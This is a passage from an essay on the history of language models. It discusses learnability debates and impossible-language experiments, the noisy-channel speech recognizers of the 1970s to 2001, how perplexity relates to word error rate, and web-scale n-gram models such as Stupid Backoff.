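The theorem requires the learner to succeed on every language in the set and for every order of sentences, including a deliberately misleading one. It also leaves out how often each sentence occurs. Suppose that "very very very good" makes up one phrase in a thousand wherever the grammar allows it. A learner who hears 10,000 phrases without it can be nearly certain that the grammar forbids it, because the chance of missing it by luck is about 1 in 22,000. J. J. Horning proved in 1969 that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free languages from examples to within any chosen margin of error.

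Norvig rightly concludes that Gold's theorem has no relevance to children, but Horning's proof doesn't show that children hear enough examples to learn a grammar. As Pereira notes, the proof gives no way to calculate how well a learner will generalize from a given number of examples.

Every learner needs some inductive bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Pereira objects to the further claim that this bias must be specific to language. Recent neural networks make that claim harder to defend. Futrell and Mahowald point out that networks with enough parameters to memorize their training data often generalize better than smaller ones, apparently because training favors simple solutions. So a learner can generalize well without a hard limit on the grammars it could represent.

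Chomsky also said that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds (about three years). Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, since training changes many parameters at once.

The amount of data is a better argument for Chomsky's side, because language models usually see several orders of magnitude more words than a child does. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, therefore limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by age 13. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on the contest's corpus, after replacing English verb endings with separate markers for singular and plural. They then swapped the network's internal representation of a singular subject for that of a plural one. Once the network had trained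 for about 1,500 steps, the swap changed the predicted marker from singular to plural nearly every time, so the network had learned to use the subject's number from roughly as many words as a child hears.

That is still only a small part of English grammar, and written sentences differ from the speech an infant hears. Building tree structures into networks has helped them learn from somewhat less data, but Futrell and Mahowald say that these networks remain far behind children. Large models have shown that a general-purpose learner can acquire much of a language's grammar from text, but we don't yet know whether it could do so from a child's experience.

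### Impossible languages

If Universal Grammar limits what people can learn, there should be conceivable languages they can't learn. The usual examples have rules that depend on counting words, such as a rule that puts "not" at a fixed position in the sentence. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, their success with English does not help explain why human languages lack such rules.

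Kallini and colleagues tested this by altering the English in the BabyLM corpus. Some of their languages shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in the same way for all sentences of the same length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. The mildest changes moved the verb's number marker four words or four tokens to the right. The researchers trained GPT-2 on each language five times and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. In every group, the version closest to English had the lowest perplexity. The gap was large for the shuffled languages, smaller for the reversed ones and minimal for those with moved markers. A closer test showed that the networks learned to predict the moved markers, though less well than markers right after the verb. Some languages were therefore harder for the networks to learn than others, but the networks could learn rules that linguists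 consider impossible.

Follow-up studies reached different conclusions about how general the preference for real languages is. Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), extended the test beyond English. According to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), their models could mostly distinguish a language from its altered versions, but some real languages were harder to learn than altered versions of other languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They concede that their tokenization and training settings, which differed from those of Kallini and colleagues, could have changed the outcome.

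By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 for natural language and 1.81 for a reversed version, from a single run of each. Results that vary this much with the setup are weak evidence for or against a humanlike bias.

Larger models bring the results closer to Chomsky's prediction. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on altered English than on a matching unaltered version:

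| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Same shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The gap nearly disappears for the counting rule but persists for random shuffles, which have no rule to learn. Jia and colleagues attribute the trend to scale, but the smallest Qwen model has smaller gaps than a Llama model with six times as many parameters, so size can't be the only cause. The billion-parameter models had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, so the experiment shows how well they adapt to a new word order, which is easier than learning an impossible language from scratch.

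Researchers also disagree about what such results mean. Bowers and Mitchell, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), argue that language models are not adequate models of human learning if they can learn even some impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald, in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), reply that people may fail the same test. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), cite the same experiment as evidence that the human brain distinguishes the two kinds of language, because they activated different brain regions.

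Researchers also have no agreed list of impossible languages. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada and colleagues call Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages arbitrary. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Potts propose using the models to find out which biases help in learning a language. One candidate is a bias toward languages in which words that predict each other are close together. Many of the alterations that gave GPT-2 the most trouble break this pattern.

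### Prediction and explanation

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky said that the field had adopted a notion of success that was new to science, one which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In a lecture the year before, he had compared this approach to filming swarms of bees and using statistics to predict their next movements. He said that real bee researchers instead run contrived experiments, far removed from natural conditions. His argument assumes that science aims to explain, and that a prediction explains nothing unless it comes from an understood principle.

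The linguist Mark Liberman, a former student of Chomsky's, objected to the example in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for work on bee communication, began studying how bees live after a laboratory scientist concluded that they were color-blind. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each of 25 days. Both men collected their observations to explain bees' behavior, and Liberman thought large collections of speech and text could serve linguists in the same way.

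Norvig argues that accurate description and insight have always coexisted in science, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. In one of Norvig's examples, each of $n$ Supreme Court justices shakes hands with all the others, for a total of $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes. A table of the totals for zero to nine justices is just as accurate, but the formula also works if Congress adds a tenth justice, and its derivation explains the totals. Chomsky could compare a language model to the table, though this would be unfair to models that handle new sentences correctly, as the networks in the agreement experiments did. But Norvig concedes that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading their values.

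After ChatGPT appeared, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued against Chomsky's position in a 2023 paper, "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Futrell and Mahowald associate him with the view that traditional theories of grammar were useless or even harmful in building the only machines that use language as people do, and that linguists should rebuild their theories on neural networks.

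Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi in "Why linguistics will thrive in the 21st century". Futrell and Mahowald connect their position with the analogy that an ornithologist has little to gain from studying jet engines, although both birds and jets fly. Katzir also replied to Piantadosi, and in 2024 Katzir and Danny Fox argued that language models fail to separate what is correct from what is likely, which is the distinction Chomsky drew in 1957. GPT-2's probabilities for the snail and crustacean examples support that distinction, although the agreement tests show that the right comparison can recover grammatical knowledge from probabilities.

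Futrell and Mahowald think language models have undermined the claim that learners need a built-in grammar, but they don't think the models replace linguistic theory, which they still consider the best account of what speakers know. Their article drew 25 commentaries. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), called it self-serving to judge the models by how well they fit one theory of grammar. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, replied that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than the models do. Philip Resnik pointed out that a machine and a person can behave alike while using different mechanisms.

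Piantadosi's evidence counts against the claim that only a learner with an innate grammar could master a language. But it can't refute Chomsky's view of what linguistics is for, because he would make the same complaint about a model that predicted text perfectly. An explanation would have to show how the network represents grammar and why human languages have the structure they do. Thomas McCoy, another commentator, suggested that networks may contain the formal structures that generative linguists proposed. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers should look for these structures, and say that finding them would be a striking victory for Chomsky's school.

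## The language model as one part of a speech recognizer, 1970s to 2001

Engineers at IBM needed to estimate the probability of a sentence while linguists were still arguing over whether such a probability meant anything. Frederick Jelinek, who led the company's speech recognition group from 1972, had nearly become a linguist. As a student of information theory at MIT, he went to Chomsky's lectures and asked Chomsky about changing fields, but his thesis adviser made him finish his doctorate first. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and recognizing speech promised to use a lot of it. His group treated speech recognition as a noisy-channel problem, following Shannon, and coined the terms "language model" and "perplexity".

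### The noisy channel

In this picture, a speaker chooses a string of words $W$, and the speaker's voice, the microphone and the signal processing turn it into acoustic data $A$. The recognizer has only $A$ and must find the most probable $W$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of any candidate:

$$P(W\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A)}$$

The denominator is the same for all candidates, so the recognizer can ignore it and choose

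$$\hat W=\arg\max_W\; P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

where "arg max" means the $W$ that makes the product largest. The first factor, the acoustic model, measures how well the sound fits the words. The second is the language model, which measures how likely anyone is to say those words in the first place.

Suppose someone says "the ship left the harbor", but the vowel comes out closer to the one in "sheep". The acoustic model might make this sound three times as probable for "sheep" as for "ship". If the language model makes the sentence with "ship" 50 times as probable as the one with "sheep", the correct sentence is still about 17 times as probable overall.

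Working recognizers modify the formula by raising $P(W)$ to a power. In the comments on Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, the speech researcher Vincent Vanhoucke gave typical powers of 12 to 16, and Liberman, who wrote the post, had seen about 30. The acoustic and language models' scores have very different ranges, partly because the acoustic model scores overlapping slices of sound as if they were independent evidence. Engineers therefore tune the power by trial, along with a penalty that controls how many words the recognizer outputs.

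Because the formula separates the two models, engineers could train the acoustic model on transcribed recordings and the language model on text alone, and they could replace either one without changing the other. Anything that assigned probabilities to strings of words could serve as the language model.

### What the slot was worth

IBM's first language model was a small artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". Since the group had written the grammar, it knew the exact probability $P(W)$ of any word sequence $W$. Around 1978 it moved on to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, for which nobody knew how to calculate $P(W)$. The group assumed it would need a grammar of English. Stan Petrick, one of its linguists, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The computer designer John Cocke suggested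 trigrams instead, which predict each word from the two before it, and the group smoothed the trigram estimates by mixing in estimates from shorter contexts. By 1984 the resulting recognizer, Tangora, named after a champion typist, transcribed speech in close to real time for people who paused between words and had trained it on their own voices.

The group saw trigrams as a stopgap but kept them because no alternative it tried was enough of an improvement. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words didn't help, and decision trees helped too little to justify the complication. In 1987 the group commissioned a large set of hand-parsed sentences from the University of Lancaster, hoping to learn a grammar from them statistically. Jelinek writes that he and his colleagues were still "sure" that a grammatical model would be better.

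"Beaten" meant fewer mistakes in the transcript. The standard measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{\text{wrong words}+\text{missing words}+\text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

By this measure, even a crude language model helped a great deal. The lecture slides *Language Modelling*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, give 1988 results for a recognizer with a vocabulary of 997 words. It got 29.4% of words wrong with no language model, 6.3% with only a list of which words could follow each word, and 4.2% with bigram probabilities.

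Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen later ran a fuller version of the test, which Language Log reports. They kept the acoustic model fixed and changed only the language model, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* made up of its 5,000 commonest words:

| Language model | Bits per word | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all words equally likely) | 12.28 | 4,987 | 69.2% |
| Unigram | 9.53 | 742 | 32.8% |
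| Bigram | 6.78 | 110 | 7.4% |
| Trigram | 5.87 | 58 | 5.1% |

Word frequencies alone removed more than half of the errors, and adding one word of context removed most of the rest. The trigram model left about five errors in every hundred words. A better language model could remove only those remaining errors that better knowledge of English could fix.

When Jelinek's group turned to machine translation in 1987, it reused the formula from speech recognition. $P(F\mid E)\,P(E)$ scores an English sentence $E$ as the source of a French sentence $F$, and $P(E)$ is again a language model of English. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first paper on the method in 1988 with the remark that "the crude force of computers is not science". The same kind of model could serve two quite different tasks, but in both it only helped to choose among candidates, and another model had to connect those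 candidates to the sound or the French.

### Does lower perplexity mean fewer errors?

Perplexity takes much less computation to measure than word error rate, so researchers wanted to know how far they could rely on it. In 1998, Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Ronald Rosenfeld tested this with more than thirty language models of various kinds. Perplexity predicted word error rate very well among n-gram models trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, and less well for other types of model.

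A general trend doesn't help a researcher much in choosing between two good models. A year later Clarkson and Robinson, in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, got a correlation of 0.955 from 50 models, and then built two models with the same perplexity, 134.4. One was an ordinary trigram model. The other was a mixture of smaller models for different topics and styles, trained on only 42% of the data so that its perplexity would match. The word error rate was 37.9% with the trigram model and 39.3% with the mixture.

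Clarkson and Robinson plotted how often each model gave the words of the test text a high, middling or low probability, and the two curves were nearly identical. The mixture's worse performance therefore had to come from the probabilities of words that were not in the text.

Perplexity ignores those words, but a recognizer can't. Take the ship again, with a vowel so unclear that the sound fits both words equally well:

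| | Probability of "ship" | Probability of "sheep" | Recognizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | ship |
| Model B | 1/50 | 1/20 | sheep |

Model B gives the true word twice the probability, so it saves one bit and has the lower perplexity, but it gets the word wrong. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, while the recognizer has to tell the correct text from the alternatives the acoustic model proposes. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) gives this difference as the probable main reason for the weak link between perplexity and recognition accuracy.

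This may also explain why perplexity and word error rate are so closely linked among similar models. A trigram model trained on more text than an otherwise identical one tends to give better estimates for both the correct words and their rivals. A model that adapts to the topic, however, can raise the probability of every word connected with shipping or farming, including the rivals, and so lower its perplexity without distinguishing the candidates any better.

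Also in 1999, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf reported the period's weakest correlation between perplexity and word accuracy, in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*. They made 47 models by mixing a few dialogs about sightseeing in Kyoto with a larger set of other conversations, varying the proportions and the cutoff for rare words. The correlation was only −0.36, where −1 would be perfect. In a second experiment, they mixed a model trained on CNN news with one trained on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and reported a correlation of 0.59 for eleven such mixtures.

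The −0.36 figure deserves less weight than its size suggests. The researchers simulated the recognizer by corrupting 13% of the speech sounds in written transcripts, and the vocabulary had 800 words. All the perplexities fell between about 4.5 and 6.5, a range so narrow that chance variation can hide a real trend. The cutoff also replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which may have made some models' perplexities look better than they were.

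Ito and colleagues proposed scoring each word by the gap between its log probability and that of its strongest rival, with limits on the gap so that hopeless and certain cases don't dominate. This raised the correlations to 0.82 and 0.81. However, they chose the limits that gave the best correlation on the same data, and the best limits differed a lot between the two experiments. Clarkson and Robinson also added information about the rival words, but this raised their correlation only from 0.966 to 0.971. Using their measure to tune real models lowered word error rates by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

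Chen's group had concluded that no other measure was an adequate substitute for word error rate. Ito and colleagues objected that developers tune the weights inside a model by trying many values, and nobody could run a recognizer thousands of times to test them. Researchers went on minimizing perplexity and hoped that recognition errors would fall too.

Perplexity was an even worse guide to error rates when comparing different tasks. According to a table in ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, from around 2000, recognizers got about 15% of words wrong on *Wall Street Journal* text with a perplexity of 200 to 250, and about 30% on conversational speech with a perplexity of only 100 to 150. Although the words in conversation were easier to predict, they were harder to recognize by sound. Recognizers also had an 8% error rate on strings of spoken letters and digits, which had just 36 possible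 words, presumably because "b", "d" and "p" sound so alike.

Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*, put the relation for a single task into a formula:

$$\text{WER}=b\times\text{perplexity}^{\,a}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $a$. Halving the perplexity multiplies the errors by $2^{-a}$, so with $a=0.5$ errors fall by 29%. But Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that in Klakow and Peters' results $a$ shrinks and $b$ grows as the sound gets harder to make out, so a law fitted to one set of recordings is unlikely to hold for another.

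### Goodman's bit of progress

By 2001 researchers had published many improvements on the trigram model, usually one at a time. Goodman put them together to see how far they would go. Besides Kneser-Ney smoothing and longer n-grams, he used four techniques:

- Caching raises the probability of words that have occurred recently in the same document.
- Clustering groups similar words into classes, much as Pereira's model did.
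- Skipping leaves a word out of the context, so that "Show Stan a good time" helps to predict the end of "Show John a good time".
- Sentence mixtures use separate models for different types of sentence, such as market reports and general news.

With 100,000 words of training text, the combination cut perplexity by 50% against a standard trigram model. This is a reduction in entropy of one bit per word, which gave the report its title. The reduction was 0.91 bits at first, and Goodman added one more component to get past 1, admitting that the gain had no practical value. With 284 million words, perplexity fell by 41%. Most of the techniques deal with a shortage of data, so they help less when text is plentiful. Sentence mixtures helped more on larger corpora, saving about 0.1 bits on the smallest and nearly 0.3 on the largest, and Goodman expected them to do better still as corpora grew.

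Longer contexts soon stopped helping. On the largest corpus, going from four-word to five-word sequences saved 0.06 bits, the sixth word saved 0.02 and the seventh 0.01. Even sequences of 20 words brought no further gain. On the smallest corpus, the gains stopped at three words. Long sequences rarely recur, so the model usually falls back on shorter ones. Scheibner and colleagues found with neural models that distant words do carry information, so the plateau is a limit of the counting method.

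When perplexity fell by 38%, the recognizer made only 8.9% fewer word errors. A recognizer that had been getting ten words in a hundred wrong would still get about nine wrong.

Some of the shortfall came from the test, in which the language model only reordered lists of 100 candidate transcripts that the recognizer had already produced. Even choosing the best transcript from every list would have left an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 10.1% for the recognizer's first choices. Goodman also left caching out of the recognition test, although it was the most useful technique for reducing perplexity on small and medium corpora. A cache works well on correct text, but in a recognizer it stores the recognizer's own output, including mistakes, and makes those mistakes more likely to recur.

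### "All hope abandon, ye who enter here"

Goodman ended the report with what he called a rant, arguing that useful reductions in word error rate from better language models were hopeless, mainly because of the computing resources they required. The full model was roughly 32 times the size of a trigram model. He could run it only by looking at the test text first and storing just the counts he needed, which no product can do. Commercial recognizers also stored trigrams in a form that made the search for words fast, and clustering didn't fit that form. Caching required users to correct every mistake as they went, which they wouldn't do. In 1999 Sven Martin and colleagues had cut errors by 12%, but their method needed four times the storage and 32 times the processor time. Goodman thought that devoting slightly more resources to the acoustic model would cut errors as much with less storage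 and computation, and that adding training text probably would too.

He also argued that perplexity made the field's progress look larger than it was. If a model had already seen 10% of the test text and could recall it perfectly, it would need almost no bits for that part and the recognizer would make no errors there, so cross-entropy and errors would both fall by 10%. If errors fall in proportion to cross-entropy, a 10% cut in perplexity, which is a cut of about 2% in cross-entropy, should remove only about 2% of errors.

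Goodman acknowledged that he had little evidence for this, and the evidence is mixed. His own result fits, since a 38% cut in perplexity saves 0.69 bits per word, about 10% of the 6.8 bits typical of a trigram model on newspaper text, and errors fell by 8.9%. But in Lee and Chen's table, going from bigrams to trigrams cut bits by 13% and errors by 31%. The rule that errors fall in proportion to bits looks too pessimistic in general, though it was about right for the improvements Goodman had tested.

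The last complaint was that papers used weak baselines. They typically pointed out that trigram models ignore distant words, offered a remedy, and compared it with a plain trigram model, but seldom with a well-smoothed five-gram model or a trigram model with a cache, both simple and well known. Each paper could therefore report progress over the trigram without showing whether its method improved on other new methods.

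Goodman was well placed to judge, since he had reimplemented most of the promising methods since 1987 and had built perhaps the best n-gram model of the time. But throughout his argument he judged language models by a recognizer's errors and assumed the computing limits of 2001. He still saw some hope in shrinking models, adapting them to new subjects, basic research (including an early neural model that he found very promising) and new uses. "Almost any machine learning problem could potentially use language modeling techniques," he wrote, and he thought finding such problems might be as useful as improving the models.

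### The same question in 2026

Recognizers have since lost the clean division into two parts. A modern system is usually one neural network that goes from sound to text, and it picks up knowledge of word sequences from the transcripts in its training data. Robertson and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters by adding noise to recordings and comparing errors on sentences that are easy and hard to predict. They fitted the relation

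$$e_{\text{easy}}=e_{\text{hard}}^{\,k}$$

where $k=1$ means that the recognizer gets no help from predictability. On clear recordings of audiobooks, an older recognizer with a separate trigram model had a $k$ of 1.34, and a large neural network with no separate language model had 1.57. If both got 20% of words wrong in the hard sentences, the older system would get about 12% wrong in the easy ones and the network about 8%. On more difficult recordings the two were much closer, at 1.43 and 1.47.

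Adding a separate language model can still make a neural speech recognizer more accurate. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) added transformer language models of many sizes to a neural recognizer and tested it on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. The best one lowered the error rate on the harder recordings from 5.00% to 3.88%. When the recognizer could use only 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, and so could learn little about word sequences by itself, the same language model lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 18.1%.

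Klakow and Peters' straight line now had a bend at a perplexity of 50. Below that point the slope was 0.267, so halving perplexity multiplies errors by $2^{-0.267}=0.83$, a 17% reduction. Above it the slope was 0.092, and halving perplexity removes only 6% of errors. A recognizer with a 4.0% error rate would drop to about 3.3% with the steeper slope and 3.75% with the shallower one.

A likely explanation for such bends comes from a different type of recognizer, which writes its transcript piece by piece and so also acts as a language model. Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated the perplexity of this internal model at 110. External models with a perplexity above about 100 made almost no difference to the errors, presumably because the internal model already supplied the information they could add. Below 100 the slope was 0.20, and it rose to 0.29 when the researchers subtracted the internal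 model's scores from the total.

The table compares these slopes with two earlier results. The first two rows each come from a single pair of models, and the later perplexities are per word piece rather than per word, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Slope | Errors removed by halving perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chen, from bigram to trigram | 0.58 | 33% |
| Best n-gram combination of 2001 | 0.19 | 13% |
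| LibriSpeech, perplexity below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| LibriSpeech, perplexity above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Conversational and other Spanish, below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| Conversational and other Spanish, above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

The Spanish recognizer was trained on 120 million words of transcripts, and its language models were trained on only about six times as much text. For LibriSpeech, the ratio was about 80 to 1. Zeineldeen and colleagues think the smaller ratio is one reason for the difference, because a language model helps most when its training text contains much that the recognizer's training data does not.

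They also found that they could change a model's perplexity without changing how it ranked candidates for the next word, by adjusting a setting called temperature, which makes the probabilities more extreme or more even. Across seven temperatures, perplexity ranged from 34.1 to 135.1, a factor of four. The word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%, and the lowest rate didn't occur at the lowest perplexity. By the power law, a better model that lowered perplexity by the same factor would have removed roughly a fifth of the errors. The researchers retuned the weight on the language model at each temperature. Because that weight also increases or reduces the differences between candidates, retuning it could undo most of the temperature's effect.

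Large language models trained on general text did not fit the old curve relating perplexity to error rate well. Two versions of Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had perplexities per word of 251 and 356 on the audiobook text, against 54.5 for a transformer trained on similar books. They still cut the error rate from 5.02% to 4.29% and 4.42%. Using a line break to mark the end of a sentence halved both perplexities but did not change the error rates. After further training on the book text and a switch to the recognizer's own vocabulary, the larger Qwen2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 3.65%. The specialized transformer, with 422 million parameters, had reached 3.75%, a difference of one word in a thousand.

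## N-gram models counted from the web, 2001 to 2014

Goodman thought in 2001 that more training text would probably help a speech recognizer as much as a cleverer language model would. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), two other Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, tested how much ordinary learning methods improved with more text. Researchers were still comparing methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were already online. The task was to pick the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Edited text nearly always has the right word, so every occurrence can serve as a training example without hand labeling. All the methods were still improving at a billion words of training text, and the choice of method mattered less than the amount of text.

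Next-word prediction also needs no hand-labeled examples, because the text supplies the answer. Banko and Brill acknowledged that for most tasks people have to label the data.

Eight years later, three Google researchers made the general case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They compared the million-word Brown Corpus with word-sequence counts that Google had released in 2006, taken from a trillion words of unfiltered, unannotated web pages full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. Halevy and colleagues thought the web text's size more than made up for these faults, because a trillion words include even rare usage. They closed by advising researchers to learn from unlabeled text and to keep all of it in a nonparametric model, which grows with the data, instead of summarizing it in a fixed set of parameters. Web-scale n-gram models followed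 both parts of this advice, while today's large language models learn from unlabeled text but summarize it in a fixed set of parameters.

### Two trillion tokens and Stupid Backoff

Google's translation group had already built such a model. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used up to 2 trillion tokens of text, about 7,000 times as much as Goodman used, and their models contained up to 300 billion n-grams. As in IBM's translation system, the language model helped choose among candidate translations.

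No single computer could hold the counts, so the group used MapReduce, Google's system for dividing a job among many machines. Each machine counted the n-grams in its own share of the text. The system then sent all the partial counts for a given n-gram to one machine, which added them up. The finished model was also spread across many machines. Looking up n-grams one at a time over the network was slow, so the translation program sent its requests in batches.

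Kneser-Ney smoothing was expensive at this scale, because it needs extra statistics about how many different words each word follows, and its probabilities have to add up to 1. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a rule they called Stupid Backoff. For three-word sequences, the score of the word $z$ after $x$ and $y$ is

$$S(z\mid x\,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{count}(x\,y\,z)}{\text{count}(x\,y)} & \text{if } \text{count}(x\,y\,z)>0\\[2ex] 0.4\times S(z\mid y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

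The same rule gives $S(z\mid y)$, and $S(z)$ is the word's share of the whole corpus. For longer sequences, the method works the same way and drops the earliest word at each step.

In the earlier example, the corpus contains "party on" 20 times but never "party on Tuesday", so the program drops "party" and looks up "on Tuesday". If "Tuesday" follows "on" 1% of the time, its score is 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004. If "on Tuesday" were missing too, the program would also drop "on" and multiply by 0.4 again. If "Tuesday" made up one word in 2,000, its score would then be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.0005, or 0.00008.

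"Stan", which followed "party on" once, keeps its full 1/20. The scores of the words that occurred after "party on" therefore already add up to 1, and every other word in the vocabulary adds to that total. So the scores aren't probabilities, and a perplexity calculated from them would be meaningless. A translation program can still use them, since it only has to rank its candidates. In a patent application on the method, Brants and colleagues say it is practical because the score comes directly from the counts, without normalizing, and a single machine can hold everything needed to compute it.

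### Gains per doubling

Without perplexity, the group had to judge its models by the translations. The usual measure was BLEU, which compares a program's output with one or more human translations:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\times b\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human translation, and $b$ is a penalty for output that is too short. Monz (2011), in *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models*, gives an example in which an Arabic-to-English system produced "the background of press statements of controversial and accused him", where the human translator had written "the background of controversial press statements and accused him". Nine of the ten words match, but only six of the nine pairs, two of the eight triples and none of the seven four-word sequences. BLEU pools such counts over a whole test set,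 so one fragment without a four-word match doesn't reduce the score to zero.

Monz summarizes the results of Brants and colleagues as a gain of about 0.5 BLEU points for each doubling of news text and about 0.15 for each doubling of general web text. News text probably helped more because the test material was news. At these rates, gaining one point takes four times as much news text, or about a hundred times as much web text. But Brants and Xu (2009), in the tutorial *Distributed Language Models*, report nearly constant improvements with each doubling, even at 2 trillion tokens.

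Kneser-Ney smoothing had performed best in every comparison in Goodman's report, and it was clearly better than Stupid Backoff on small corpora. The difference shrank as the corpus grew, because smoothing matters most for rare or missing sequences, and a larger corpus has usable counts for more of the sequences in any test. Only Stupid Backoff required little enough computation to train on the full web corpus. A researcher who had compared the two on a few million words would have rejected the method that made it possible to train the largest model. Researchers still use Stupid Backoff. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), a study of neural models, uses it with the original factor of 0.4 to estimate n-gram probabilities.

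Translation systems later changed places completely as data grew. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, show BLEU scores for three systems trained on eleven different amounts of translated text, from under a million to several hundred million English words:

| System | Smallest amount | Sixth of eleven | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
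| Phrase-based, with a large language model | 21.8 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| Phrase-based | 16.4 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| Neural | 1.6 | 22.4 | 31.1 |

The phrase-based systems piece together translations of short phrases. Adding a large language model raised their score by 5.4 points when translated text was scarce and by 1.8 when it was plentiful. The neural system was useless with the smallest amount of translated text and overtook both phrase-based systems only near the largest amount.

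### Cleaning the web

Not everyone could reproduce Google's gains. In *Deviations in language models on the web*, a post to a mailing list for corpus researchers, Osborne (2010) called it "next-to-impossible" to get anything from web text that improved machine translation. Osborne had built a five-gram model from 144 billion tokens, after removing spam and duplicates, and suspected that phrase frequencies on the web differed from those in any edited text.

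The counts that Google had released were also hard to use, because they left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, although Kneser-Ney smoothing depends on the rare ones, and included many copies of the same boilerplate. *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014) fixed both problems with a public collection of web pages. In its English text, the line "Add to" occurred 1.37 billion times and "Unblock User" 712 million times. Keeping one copy of each line removed about 80% of the English data and left 975 billion tokens.

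By then better software had made Kneser-Ney smoothing practical. Buck and colleagues estimated a model from 535 billion tokens in 8.2 days on one machine, and their full English model took up 5.6 terabytes. On English news it had a perplexity of 59, against 94 for a combination of all the smaller, cleaner corpora they had. In French, for which they had only 49 billion tokens of web text, the cleaner corpora gave the better result, with a perplexity of 62 against 66.

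Adding the web models to strong translation systems raised BLEU by between 0.5 points (English to German) and 1.4 points (English to Hindi). In a separate English to Spanish test, the first 50 million lines of web text raised BLEU by 0.5 points on the 2012 test set and 0.6 on the 2013 set, while 1.3 billion lines raised it by 1.9 and 1.1. Between those sizes, each doubling of the text added about 0.3 points on the 2012 set and 0.1 on the 2013 set. The figure for web text from 2007 falls between the two. Buck and colleagues warn that some test sentences may have been in the crawl, which would inflate the gains.

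At the time, counting was also the only practical way to learn from this much text. A count model needs a single pass over its corpus, whereas a neural network learns by many small adjustments. In *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models*, Chen, Grangier and Auli (2015) trained a neural model for a week and found that it gained very little from data beyond 500 million tokens. They attributed this to limited training time and hardware.

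### Why a trillion words weren't enough

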